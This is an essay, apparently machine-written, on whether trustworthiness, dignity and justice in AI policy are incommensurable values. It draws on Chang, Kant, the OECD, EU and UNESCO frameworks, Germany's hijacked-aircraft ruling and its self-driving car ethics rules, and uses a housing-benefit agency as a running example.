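# The incommensurability of trustworthiness, dignity and justice in AI design

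## What does it mean to call values incommensurable?

In ethics, two values are incommensurable if they lack a common measure. Liberty and equality are a standard example. Philosophers also apply the word to options, such as two careers or two public policies. The idea matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because policies for AI systems commonly call for systems that are trustworthy, respect human dignity and are just. Anyone who builds, buys or audits such a system needs to know whether more of one value can make up for less of another, and whether a single scale could measure all three.

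The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics, where the Pythagoreans discovered that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. Aristotle later used the word for values so different that no single unit, such as money, might measure them, though he allowed that a stipulated currency could serve for practical purposes. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) that the side and diagonal are not truly incommensurable, because the real numbers put both lengths on one scale, with the side at 1 and the diagonal at √2.

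Modern writers use the word for several loosely related ideas. Three of them matter most here:

- Two values share no scale, so no unit measures both.
- No amount of one value makes up for a loss of the other.
- Of two options, neither is better than the other, and they are not equally good either.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject another, but this is easy to miss because the same word is used for different claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), as revised in 2021, recommended keeping the word for the lack of a scale with units. The encyclopedia entry that Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh revised in June 2025 uses it for items when neither is better and they are not equally good. It is safest to say whether one means values or options. Values are incommensurable when no common scale measures them, and two options are incommensurable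 when neither is better and they are not equally good.

Suppose a public agency has to choose among three designs for deciding housing benefit claims. Under design A, software decides every claim by the same rules and auditors check the results, but no claimant gets a hearing. Under design B, a caseworker meets every claimant before deciding, but decisions take longer and two caseworkers may treat similar claims differently. Design C is a moderate mixture, in which software does part of the work and some claimants meet a caseworker.

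### No common scale

A cardinal scale is a scale with units, and there are two main kinds. A yardstick measures ratios, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. A Fahrenheit thermometer measures only differences, because its zero does not mark an absence of heat, so 20°F is ten degrees warmer than 10°F but not twice as hot. Two values are incommensurable if neither kind of scale can measure both. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, makes up a unit to show how odd it sounds to measure such values on one scale. Nobody can say that the intellectual satisfaction of a career in philosophy is 10 "flourishons" greater than the financial security of a career in law. On this view, the agency could not say that a hearing is worth 1.4 times as much as an audit either.

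The claim has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, no single unit measures every value. This is already a problem for a cost-benefit analysis that converts lives, rights and equipment into dollars and treats the total as an accurate record of what people gain and lose. In the strong form, no unit measures even two particular values. The weak form still allows trustworthiness and justice, for example, to share a unit, as long as some other value can't be measured in it.

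The usual argument for incommensurable values starts from people's attitudes. If one unit measured the value of both a child and a beach holiday, a parent's attitudes to losing each should differ only in degree, with one child worth perhaps twenty holidays. Few parents would describe their attitudes that way. Chang thinks units are also missing in ordinary cases. It is hard to believe that apple pie with whipped cream gives exactly 1.43 units more pleasure than apple pie without it, yet anyone who likes cream can easily choose between the two.

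People can rank things they cannot measure. A ranking without units is called ordinal: it puts items in order without specifying the distances between them. The Greeks could see that the diagonal of a square is longer than its side even when they had no number for how much longer. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 1997 collection on incommensurability, Chang calls it a platitude of measurement theory that comparison needs no unit. One act, for example, can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units.

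Suppose the agency ranks B first, C second and A third. On an ordinal scale, it can record this as 3, 2 and 1 or as 90, 12 and 5, because both sets of numbers give the same order and the sizes of the gaps mean nothing. On a cardinal scale, the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful. If u is a correct set of numbers on a scale like Fahrenheit, the only other correct sets have the form au + b, with a greater than zero. Converting Fahrenheit to Celsius is a change of this kind. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested a middle position, in which some comparisons have a size, but only an imprecise one. For example, a judge might compare two poets fairly exactly but a poet with a historian only roughly.

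It is therefore a common mistake to infer that two options cannot be ranked because the values behind them share no unit. The reverse inference, from options that cannot be ranked to values that share no unit, is sound. If a single cardinal scale measured the overall value of both options, one would score higher or they would score the same, so they would not be incommensurable.

### No making up for a loss

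Chang lists a separate sense of "incommensurable" in which a gain in one value does not compensate for a loss in the other. Philosophers also call this noncompensability. Suppose someone is offered a thrilling job in a city far from all their friends. If exciting work cannot replace friendship, they will miss something whichever way they choose.

The phrase "make up for" has two readings, and the claim is much stronger on one of them. It can mean that nothing of value is missing after the exchange. Exchanges often fail this test. In an example from the 2025 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a person chooses two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one scoop of chocolate. The person may prefer the vanilla and still miss the chocolate, since no amount of vanilla tastes like chocolate. Chang accepts that values that share no unit cannot replace each other "without remainder", even when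 one option is better overall.

On the other reading, making up for a loss means leaving things at least as good overall, which is possible even without a common unit. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with a textbook case from economics, in which a shopper is indifferent between a basket of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a basket of 1 apple and 7 oranges. For this shopper, three more oranges make up for the loss of two apples. Economists can assign numbers to the baskets, but the numbers only record the order of the shopper's preferences and are not meant to measure any inner sensation.

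An exchange rate is how much of one value people treat as making up for a given loss of another. The shopper has one, at least for these baskets. Other cases may have none that holds generally. The philosopher David Wiggins called two values incommensurable when "there is no general way in which A and B trade off" across all the situations in which people meet them. Even then, people may be able to rank the options case by case. The agency could decide that a hearing justifies a short delay when a family faces eviction, but not when the only question is a misspelt address. It would know what to do in both cases without having a fixed exchange rate between speed and hearings.

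### Neither better, worse nor equal

The agency has to specify in what respect A might be better than B before it can compare them. One stick can be greater than another only in some respect, such as length or mass, and Chang holds that the same is true of evaluative comparisons. Chang calls this respect a covering consideration, written V. A full comparison therefore has three places, as in "X is better than Y with respect to V." Even apples and oranges are easy to rank with respect to preventing scurvy. If V does not apply to the things at all, as tastiness does not apply to the number four, the question of how they compare does not arise.

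*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) allows V to be a bare list of whatever is relevant, under a name such as "goodness as a career", rather than a deep value that unites all the others. For the agency, a suitable V is "good as a way of deciding benefit claims", which might cover accuracy, speed, consistency, openness to checks and the claimant's chance to be heard. A is better than B on speed and worse on the claimant's chance to be heard, but the agency cannot conclude from either result which is the better way of deciding claims.

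People often change V without noticing. Chang describes a piano competition whose judge must reward musical talent. The judge defends the choice of winner by saying that her phrasing was delightful, and the loser can fairly reply that phrasing is only one part of musical talent. The agency would make the same switch if it called A the better way of deciding claims but defended that judgment only by pointing to A's speed.

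With V fixed, the small-improvement test tests whether two options are incommensurable. Versions of it go back to the 1950s, and in 1986 Joseph Raz applied it to a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Here, A+ is a slightly better version of A, and every comparison below is with respect to V.

1. Neither of the two options, A and B, is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
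3. Yet A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good.
5. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse and not equal.

Step 4 depends on the principle that if two things are equally good with respect to V, either can replace the other in any comparison with respect to V. If A and B were equally good, B could replace A in line 2, and A+ would be better than B. That contradicts line 3, so A and B are not equally good. Step 5 only adds line 1 to that result.

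Suppose an official at the agency knows both designs well and concludes that neither A nor B is the better way of deciding benefit claims. The software team then offers A+, which is the same as A except that its decision letters are clearer, so it is better than A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B. But the official may well think that A+ is not better than B, because clearer letters don't settle the choice between consistent rules and a hearing for everyone. In that case, A and B are incommensurable rather than equally good.

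For the test to work, the improvement must be definite, since one too slight to notice proves nothing. It must also count under V. A cheaper office cleaning contract, for example, would not make A a better way of deciding claims. The conclusion depends mostly on the official's judgements in lines 1 and 3, because it is deduced from them.

If the test succeeds, its result contradicts completeness, the axiom of standard decision theory that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. But philosophers dispute this conclusion, and some explain the same pattern of judgements by ignorance, vagueness or a fourth relation called parity. Parity is the reason for keeping "incomparable" as a separate word. Options are incomparable when no positive relation of value holds between them, and on Chang's view options can be incommensurable without being incomparable.

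### Why a strict priority is still a ranking

A claimants' association might reject that official's view of A and B and say that no gain in speed, however large, could justify taking away a hearing. This would give hearings lexical priority over speed, meaning that any gain in the first value outranks every gain in the second, much as words in a dictionary are sorted by their first letter before their second. The philosopher James Griffin calls this relation trumping and counts it as a form of incommensurability.

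A rule that puts the quality of the hearing first and speed second still ranks the designs. One design is better than another if it gives claimants a better hearing, or if the hearings are equally good and it gives a decision sooner, even by one minute. As long as the designs can be ordered by hearing and by speed separately, the rule orders all of them. It ranks B above A, so line 1 of the small-improvement test fails.

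The association can therefore consistently say that nothing makes up for a lost hearing and that it never faces a hard choice between designs. Its values could even share a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that priorities of this kind are compatible with cardinal measurement, since one could still say precisely how much better the higher-ranked option is.

Incommensurability also differs from priority in being symmetric. If A is incommensurable with B, then B is incommensurable with A, whereas a priority runs only one way. Chang uses this point against the claim that friendship and money are incomparable. People who refuse to sell a friend are ranking the two, because they think the friend is worth emphatically more.

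Priority can also be milder, as in what Griffin calls discontinuity, where one value outranks any amount of the other only past some threshold. The association might insist on one proper meeting for each claimant and then weigh speed against holding a second. Chang doubts that any value has priority over another in the abstract, apart from a covering consideration. Suppose an emergency-room doctor could save lives efficiently for 20 hours a day, but works 16 and spends some of the rest over fine meals. She has made no mistake about the value of life, even though human life seems plainly to outrank good food, because what matters in her choice includes living a balanced life of her own.

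### Incompatibility, uncertainty and disagreement

Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas who did much to popularise the belief in plural values, applied "incommensurable" to values that cannot all be fully realised together, such as justice and mercy. Such values are better called incompatible. Two requirements can be incompatible even when they share a scale. An hour that a caseworker spends in a meeting is an hour not spent on the backlog, and the agency counts both in hours. Values can also be incommensurable without conflicting. If a new design offered better hearings and better audits than B and matched it in everything else, the agency could choose it without comparing the value of hearings with that of audits.

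Uncertainty is a lack of information. If the agency does not know how often A wrongly rejects a claim, it can run a trial to find out. But if the options are incommensurable, the choice is still hard after the trial. Wang illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, the choice would still have been hard. Wang acknowledges that a minority think such hardness is always ignorance of some kind, but uncertainty and incommensurability are distinct ideas even if that minority is right about the cases.

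A similar distinction appears in *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on aligning AI systems with human values. It describes incommensurability as structural, meaning that researchers have not found the right weighting of values because "there is no right weighting to know". The paper also makes a claim about options when it says that methods that treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable get something right about the structure of value. This does not follow from the claim about values, because a particular pair of outcomes may have a ranking even if there is no right weighting.

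A single official can face incommensurable options without disagreeing with anyone, by finding that neither design is better and that they are not equally good. If two managers at the agency disagree, with one ranking A above B and the other ranking B above A, each has a complete ranking and neither faces incommensurable options. They have to decide whose ranking should prevail or how to combine the two.

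## What kind of value is each of the three?

Trustworthiness, dignity and justice entered AI policy together, mostly through documents that international bodies adopted between 2019 and 2021. In these documents, trustworthiness is usually the heading, and dignity and justice are among the items under it, so it is unclear what it would mean to weigh trustworthiness against the other two.

### Where AI policy names the three values

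The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted it in May 2019, and the May 2024 revision is still current in 2026. It contains five principles "for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". The second says that everyone who builds or runs an AI system should respect "human-centred values", including dignity, fairness, social justice, freedom, privacy and labour rights. In 2024 its heading changed from "Human-centred values and fairness" to a longer one that refers to the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, but both versions of the principle include dignity and social justice. The OECD describes the five principles as complementary and does not rank them. By the 2024 update, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed them, according to the OECD's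 *Evolving with innovation*.

An expert group appointed by the European Commission presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for it. People must be able to oversee the system and make their own decisions, the system must be safe and technically robust, and those who run it must protect privacy and manage data properly. The other four requirements are transparency, fairness (which includes diversity and non-discrimination), accountability, and the well-being of society and the environment. Dignity appears a step earlier rather than among the requirements, as one of the fundamental rights on which the guidelines base four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (openness about how a system reaches its decisions).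 The draft of December 2018 had a "principle of justice", which the final text replaced with the principle of fairness.

In the same month, the Commission linked the trustworthiness of AI to the values of the European Union. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2019)168* (2019) reproduces the passage, which lists respect for human dignity first among the Union's founding values. Justice appears in the next sentence, which describes the member states' societies.

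UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which 193 states adopted in November 2021, has the clearest structure of the three. It sets out four values and ten principles. The first value includes human dignity and human rights, and the fourth is "peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Trustworthiness is in neither list. UNESCO describes it as "an outcome of the operationalization of the principles", meaning that a system becomes trustworthy once people have put the principles into practice. States apply the recommendation voluntarily. The United Nations was still presenting it to the public in March 2026, in UN India's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

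### Trustworthiness as a policy umbrella and as warranted reliance

Trustworthiness in the EU sense is an umbrella term. According to the summary in the AI Standards Hub's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), each of the three components is necessary and none is sufficient. Software that decided every housing claim correctly but broke data protection law would not be trustworthy in this sense, and neither would lawful, well-meant software that kept crashing.

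European lawmakers then gave the word a more specific meaning. In *Legal Provocations for HCI*, Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022) studied the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which has since become law. They concluded that trustworthiness in the proposal is fundamentally a matter of managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The proposal classed AI systems that control access to public benefits as high-risk, so an agency's supplier would have had to test its software, document it, manage its risks and design it for human oversight. A supplier can do all of this and still leave some risk, so a system that is trustworthy in the legal sense may fall short of the experts' ideal.

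Engineers have long used a narrower sense of "trustworthy". Urquhart and colleagues quote the computer scientist Brian Randell, who calls a computer system trustworthy when "reliance can justifiably be placed on the service it delivers". By this definition, the system has to do its job well, and the people relying on it need good grounds for believing that it does.

Many philosophers think that trust involves more than reliance. Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily walk. Annette Baier pointed out that if Kant had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them but would not have let them down, because they were relying on his habit and not on any concern for them. For Baier, the difference is goodwill. We trust people when we count on them to care about us or about what we have put in their hands. For Katherine Hawley, the difference is commitment. Trustworthy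 people keep the commitments they have and avoid taking on ones they can't keep. Both accounts require more than competence for someone to be trustworthy.

Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that an AI system cannot be trustworthy in this fuller sense, because it feels no goodwill and nobody can properly hold it responsible. On his view, people should call it reliable at most. Training can make a model behave considerately, which makes it more dependable, but behaviour produced this way is weak evidence of goodwill.

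Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp offer a thinner account that also covers artefacts. They propose that something is trustworthy if it is strongly enough disposed to meet its obligations, and that an artefact's obligations come from its function, so a knife ought to cut. But some functions work against the people who do the trusting. The recommendation software in a video app may have the function of keeping people watching, and may fulfil it very reliably by feeding a compulsive habit. Few viewers would call it worthy of their trust. One way to fix the account is to derive a system's obligations from the role it fills. A caseworker owes claimants reasons for a decision, so software that takes over the caseworker's role also takes on that obligation, unless agency staff can give the reasons instead.

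That repair seems right, but it does not give the software goodwill or a commitment of its own. UNESCO wants people always to be able to attribute responsibility for an AI system to a person or a legal entity, which fits the philosophical point. When a claimant trusts design A, some of the competence they rely on is the software's, but only the agency can be committed to treating them properly.

Some writers go further and deny that trustworthiness is a property of systems. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, start from Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through relationships with others. They see trust as a relation that people build over time through honesty, shared work and repair after failures. They criticise the EU framework for treating trust as something that developers can design into a product and auditors can certify.

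One of their illustrations is software that helps clinicians prescribe antibiotics. Patients, clinicians, pharmacists and developers would agree together on the goal and on what counts as success, such as fewer inappropriate prescriptions with no extra delay in treatment. Patients could decide how others reuse their data, and could refuse without penalty. The example illustrates the method without testing it, so it is not evidence that the method produces more trust or better prescribing.

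The Ubuntu account explains a kind of distrust that the engineering sense leaves out. If the agency once wrongly accused a whole neighbourhood of fraud, people there may reasonably distrust design A, however low its error rate is. But the Ubuntu account is less convincing as an account of trustworthiness, because a long and warm relationship between a community and an agency would not make software that gets claims wrong any safer to rely on.

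Researchers have not settled on one sense either. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviews papers from AIES and FAccT, two major conferences on AI ethics. Of the 241 papers from 2018 to 2025 that contained the word "trustworthiness", it covers the 43 that contributed to understanding the concept. Their seven themes include transparency, auditing, technical reliability and the human-like impression that some systems make. Transparency came up in 21 of the 43 papers, but safety and reliability in only three each, which is odd if trustworthiness means warranted reliance. The review also describes a disagreement over whether people should trust a system because they can see how it works, or because it has a good record whatever goes on inside it. In 34 of the papers, the review found no explicit attempt to verify or validate the claims about trustworthiness.

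Mehrotra and colleagues say there is no single correct way to make the separate characteristics of trustworthiness commensurable so that they can be added up. For example, nothing settles how much trustworthiness a given explainability score amounts to. This is their own view, not a finding from the 43 papers. If they are right, the problem of a common scale arises within trustworthiness itself, even without comparing it to dignity or justice.

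### Dignity and justice

Dignity is a status that persons hold. UNESCO calls it inherent and inviolable, and ties it to "the intrinsic and equal worth of each individual human being". A claimant does not earn this status by filling in the form correctly, or gain more of it from a good hearing. A design can change whether the agency respects the status, for instance by listening to people instead of handling them as case numbers. Although everyone has the same dignity, some failures to respect it can be worse than others. Policy documents also use the word for things that come in degrees. The 2018 EU draft counted the satisfaction of people's essential needs as an element of dignity, and a person's needs can be half met. Whether anyone may weigh respect for dignity against other goods is a separate question.

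Justice is a property of how people are treated relative to one another. Suppose the agency takes nine weeks to decide a claim. Nobody can tell from the claimant's file alone whether that wait was unjust in this sense, because it depends on how long other people with similar claims waited and whether there was a good reason for any difference. The agency could also cut the average wait and make matters less just, if all the gains went to people already at the front of the queue. Philosophers disagree about which differences in treatment are unjust, and some count as unjust any failure to give a person what they are due, even when everyone else fares equally badly. But even they can accept that comparison between people is a large part of the subject.

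Trustworthiness therefore belongs to a system or the organisation behind it, dignity to a person, and justice to a pattern of treatment across many people. Unlike dignity and justice, trustworthiness is good only when it serves a good purpose, since a smuggler can have a thoroughly trustworthy driver. The OECD values trustworthiness partly for its results, as a "key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI".

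This alone does not show that the values are incommensurable. One person's height and the difference in height between two people are facts about different things, yet both are measured in centimetres. Showing that trustworthiness, dignity and justice share no scale requires an argument about the values themselves.

### Does trustworthiness already include the other two?

One objection to weighing trustworthiness against dignity and justice is that trustworthiness, in the EU sense, includes the other two. A system is trustworthy in this sense only if it is ethical, and ethical only if it respects people's dignity and treats them fairly. The question of whether a gain in trustworthiness could make up for a loss of dignity is then malformed, because it treats dignity as separate from trustworthiness. Any score that lists all three values also counts dignity and justice twice.

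Loi comes close to this objection in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, the AlgorithmWatch response to the 2018 draft. He asks what makes AI trustworthy in addition to being reliable or ethical, and why anyone needs a code for "trustworthy AI" rather than an ordinary code of ethics. If a system only has to be reliable and ethical to be trustworthy, trustworthiness is not a third value beside dignity and justice.

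As a warning about scores, the objection is correct, and the effect can be large. Suppose for the sake of argument that the agency could rate a design from 0 to 10 for reliability (r), respect for dignity (d) and justice (j), and that it defines trustworthiness as the average of the three:

T = (r + d + j) / 3

If the agency then averages trustworthiness with dignity and justice, the total is

(T + d + j) / 3 = r/9 + 4d/9 + 4j/9

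Reliability has dropped from a third of the score to a ninth, and dignity and justice have each risen to four ninths. If the agency thinks that dignity and justice deserve the extra weight, it should choose that weighting openly rather than get it by accident from a definition, as it would here.

The objection does not show that the values never conflict. Even if dignity is part of trustworthiness, the agency can still ask whether a loss of dignity is worth accepting for the sake of the other parts. The EU guidelines say that where tensions arise between lawfulness, ethics and robustness, "society should endeavour to align them", which is an aim but not a method. UNESCO also accepts that its values and principles may conflict, and calls for an assessment in context. So the umbrella sense does not remove the conflicts, and it makes them harder to name because the same word now covers both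 sides.

If trustworthiness means only warranted reliance, it makes sense to ask whether it is commensurable with dignity and justice. Reliability and good evidence of it do not include dignity or justice, so the comparison counts neither value twice, and people can ask what they would give up for more trustworthiness.

### Auditing the housing interviews

Good evidence often requires records about people. According to Loi's response, the EU draft's call for systems to document their decisions and the whole process behind them may conflict with the privacy of the people those decisions affect. UNESCO describes privacy as "a right essential to the protection of human dignity", so such a conflict can affect dignity too.

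Under design B, claimants may have to tell their caseworker about illness, debt or violence at home. Auditors can hardly check whether caseworkers treat similar claims alike unless they hear what each claimant said. If the agency records every meeting, claimants have better grounds for relying on its decisions. But they also have to describe some of the worst parts of their lives on tape to get help with housing, and many people would find that degrading.

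The agency can reduce the conflict by recording only a random sample of meetings, but this weakens the evidence. Suppose one meeting in 1,000 ends in a particular kind of wrongful rejection, which an auditor would always recognise from the recording. With 500 recordings, the auditors have about a 61% chance of seeing no such case (0.999⁵⁰⁰). With 3,000 recordings, the chance falls to about 5%. Safeguards such as removing names and deleting the tapes after the audit would make each recording less intrusive, though the claimant would still have to speak in front of a recorder.

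The conflict remains if trustworthiness is used in the umbrella sense. Privacy and accountability are both among the seven EU requirements, and the experts included auditability in accountability. Intrusive recording therefore makes the agency less trustworthy in terms of privacy and more trustworthy in terms of accountability. The agency still has to decide how many meetings to record, because it can't have both the strongest evidence and the least intrusion.

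Warranted reliance can conflict with justice as well. If the agency publishes the exact rules that design A applies, outsiders can check the software's decisions against them. But according to Loi's response, some regulators have worried that people who understand the logic of a system can adjust their behaviour to suit it, which may be unfair to those who don't. A claimant with a paid adviser could learn which words in an application lead to a faster decision, while a claimant with the same needs and no adviser would wait longer.

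## Can human dignity be weighed against anything else?

A housing agency that records its interviews accepts some loss of dignity in return for better evidence. On one influential view, nobody may make this exchange, because dignity has no price. The view goes back to Immanuel Kant. Germany's constitutional court has applied it to hijacked aircraft, and a German government commission has applied it to self-driving cars. But people who say that dignity has no price can mean different things, and an agency would have to build different systems depending on which meaning it accepted.

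### Price and dignity in Kant

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, divides things into those with a price and those with a dignity. A thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while a thing with a dignity "admits of no equivalent". Kant gives skill and hard work a market price, because people need them, and gives wit and a lively imagination an "affective price", because people enjoy them. Only morality, and humanity insofar as it is capable of morality, has dignity. An employer who loses a good clerk can replace the clerk's skill, but not the person, by hiring another who is just as good.

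Kant also puts dignity "infinitely far above all price" and, in the same sentence, denies that anyone can bring the two into "computation or comparison". These claims are hard to reconcile, since putting one thing above another already compares them. Readers reach different views of what dignity rules out depending on which claim they stress.

The views give different answers in an invented case. Every year the agency falsely accuses 50 honest families of fraud, and its appeals staff fail to notice. A manager proposes to falsely accuse five other honest families on purpose, without telling them it is a test, to see whether the staff catch the mistake. The staff would learn enough from the test to end the 50 accidental accusations a year. In this case, every false accusation is an equally serious failure to respect a family's dignity.

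On one view, dignity has lexical priority over everything with a price, so no saving of time or money could justify a single violation. But the agency may still count violations, and five are fewer than 50, so the manager's test goes ahead. An agency with this view would compare designs by the number of violations and use cost and speed only to break ties.

Another view is that dignity does not add up across persons. Humiliating fifty families is not ten times as bad as humiliating five, because the families do not hold shares in a common stock of dignity. The manager can then no longer use the numbers to defend the test, nor can the families use them to object to it, so the two options are left unranked. The agency would give up any total score for dignity and look separately at what each design does to each group of claimants. It could still rank some designs, since B is better than A with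 respect to dignity if A humiliates everyone B does and other people as well.

On the remaining view, dignity is a constraint on action, not a quantity. The agency may not use five families as test equipment, whatever harm the test would prevent. Kant's description of humanity as an end "never to be acted against" fits this view well. Under this constraint, the agency first discards every design that involves treating someone as a mere tool, then compares the rest on accuracy, speed and cost. The first step takes only a yes-or-no judgement about each design, so the agency doesn't have to measure dignity or set an exchange rate for it.

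Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, argues that Kant must have meant dignity as a constraint. If dignity were a value, even an infinite one, it would be commensurable with itself. This would rule out trading a person for money, but it would permit violating one person's dignity to prevent two violations elsewhere. Bader calls the result a "utilitarianism of rights" and cites Robert Nozick's remark that Kant would then have told us to minimise the use of people merely as means, instead of forbidding it.

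Some philosophers reply that we should honour certain values rather than try to produce as much of them as possible. Bader rejects this as a reading of Kant, for whom the things we bring about and the things we respect belong to different categories. That answer depends on Kant's theory of value, which few people who care about dignity have studied or need to accept. Bader also infers too quickly that if dignity has the same value in everyone, it can be traded between people. It might have the same value in everyone and still not add up. But refusing to add only removes the manager's argument, and dignity must also work as a constraint if it is to protect the five families.

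### The hijacked aircraft

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let its armed forces shoot down an aircraft intended for use as a weapon against human lives. President Horst Köhler signed it but urged the country's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, to review it, as DW reported in *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* (2006). The court struck the provision down in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*.

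According to the press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), the Court found that the federal government had no power to make such a law, a ground unrelated to dignity. The Court could have stopped there, but it also held that shooting down an aircraft with innocent people aboard violates their right to life together with the guarantee of human dignity. The hijackers already treat the helpless passengers and crew as objects, and the state would also treat them as "mere objects" by killing them to save others.

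The Court considered the main defences of the law. It called the idea that passengers consent to the risk when they board a "preposterous fiction". It held that a life has the same protection however short it will be, and so rejected the argument that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. It also rejected the claim that they had become part of the weapon, because this too treated them as things. It left open whether citizens might owe the state their lives in an emergency, because a hijacking of this kind does not threaten the existence of the state.

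The Court also took uncertainty into account. A pilots' association told it that information about events on board is vague at best, even in ideal weather, so a minister would often have to give the order on suspicion alone. The Court said that deliberately killing innocent people under a statute was inconceivable, "especially" given such doubts. That wording suggests that uncertainty strengthened the case but wasn't essential to it. The reply about short lives would hold even if the minister knew exactly what was happening on board.

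The judges treated dignity as a constraint, so they did not compare the number of people on board with the number on the ground. If they had held only that dignity outranks goods that have a price, they would have had to ask which choice led to fewer violations.

The Court reached the opposite result for an aircraft carrying only the attackers. Attackers also have dignity, but the state does not treat them as objects when it holds them responsible for their choices, and they can save themselves by turning away. Here the Court applied its ordinary proportionality test, which includes weighing the harm of a measure against the interests it protects. The constraint therefore determined which cases the judges could weigh.

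### The self-driving car

The same idea came up again eleven years later, in a setting where engineers had to write it into software. In 2017 the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by Germany's transport minister and chaired by the former Constitutional Court judge Udo Di Fabio, published 20 rules. Under rule 7, a car must accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. The commission knew that this lexical priority could go wrong, for example if damage to a road tanker caused an oil spill. It adopted the rule anyway because it judged that engineers could build it and that it would prevent the most harm in most cases.

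Rule 9 covers conflicts between one person's safety and another's. It forbids choosing between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and it forbids offsetting victims against one another. But under the same rule, "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable." These provisions seem to contradict each other, because if a car may not sacrifice one person to save three, it is hard to see how a programmer may aim for fewer casualties.

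The commission's answer depends on the fact that nobody knows who will be hurt at the time the programmer writes the code. A program that lowers the risk equally for every road user is in the interest of each of them, including those it will eventually harm. The commission compares this to vaccination, which makes everyone safer even though a few people, whom nobody can identify beforehand, will suffer serious side effects.

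In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, crashes kill ten a year and everyone runs the same risk, one in 10,000. A new program makes cars brake earlier and cuts the deaths to six. Some of the six might have survived under the old program, but each of them had good reason to want the new one.

Now suppose that 20,000 of the residents never ride in a car. Another program cuts the deaths to six, as early braking does, but by swerving onto the pavement whenever fewer people are standing there than in the road. Deaths among people who ride fall from eight to two, while deaths among those who never ride rise from two to four, doubling their risk. The commission's reasoning excludes this program, and so does the last sentence of rule 9, under which people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't. A more workable condition is that nobody's risk goes up, because "in equal measure",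 taken literally, would also exclude many good programs. A cyclist and a lorry driver rarely gain the same amount from the same program.

The rules conflict when applied to a swerving program in a town where everyone walks and rides equally often. The program lowers everyone's risk by the same amount, so it is permissible under the argument from equal risk. But when it runs, it steers the car into one previously safe pedestrian to spare three people in the road. This is offsetting, which the commission classifies as wrong without exception.

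The commission says its case differs from that of the aircraft because nobody knows the victims in advance. But nobody knew the future passengers either when parliament passed the Aviation Security Act, and the Court struck that law down even though it might also have lowered everyone's risk of dying in an attack. If equal risk were enough to justify the swerving car, it would be hard to explain why it did not justify the law.

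Reading the permission narrowly makes the rules consistent. Programmers may reduce injuries by making the car brake earlier, drive more slowly or keep a greater distance, but not by aiming it at someone who was out of danger. The commission did not word the distinction this way, but rule 8 supports it, because under that rule nobody can program a genuine choice between one life and another in an ethically unquestionable way. No reading settles what the car should do if several people are already in its path and it will hit some of them whatever it does. Hitting as few as possible seemed reasonable to the commission, but its members could not agree and asked for more research.

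### Dignity in the EU guidelines

The 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI from the EU's expert group also treat human dignity as absolute. They warn that some conflicts have no ethically acceptable trade-off, and give dignity as an example of something that cannot be balanced against anything else. They do not specify whether this means a priority, a ban on adding or a constraint, so a developer trying to follow them would have to guess whether they allow the manager's test.

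The group gave developers little help with this. The European Commission describes the self-assessment checklist the group presented in 2020 as a practical tool for the guidelines' seven requirements, which leave dignity out. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta reported that industry representatives in the group had removed unalterable ethical principles from the text. The general statement about dignity stayed in, perhaps because it restricts companies much less than a list of systems they must never build. The EU AI Act recalls the guidelines in a recital and repeats that AI should respect human dignity, but keeps this separate from its legally binding requirements.

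### When dignity conflicts with dignity

An absolute rule is hard to defend if people can't always obey it. The people on the ground below a hijacked aircraft have dignity, as its passengers do, and the German constitution obliges the state to protect dignity as well as to respect it. If both duties were absolute in the same way, the government would break one of them whatever it did.

The Federal Constitutional Court avoided this by treating the duties differently. The state has wide discretion over how it protects people, but it may use only means that the constitution allows, and it may never disregard the dignity of the passengers. A government can always obey this rule by not shooting. It may then have to watch more people die, which is why the judgment remains controversial among lawyers and philosophers.

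This solution works less well for the housing agency. If caseworkers humiliate claimants in private meetings, the agency cannot say that it is merely failing to protect people from strangers, because the caseworkers are its own staff. If it records every meeting to prevent this, many claimants will find the recording degrading, so the agency seems to violate someone's dignity whether or not it records.

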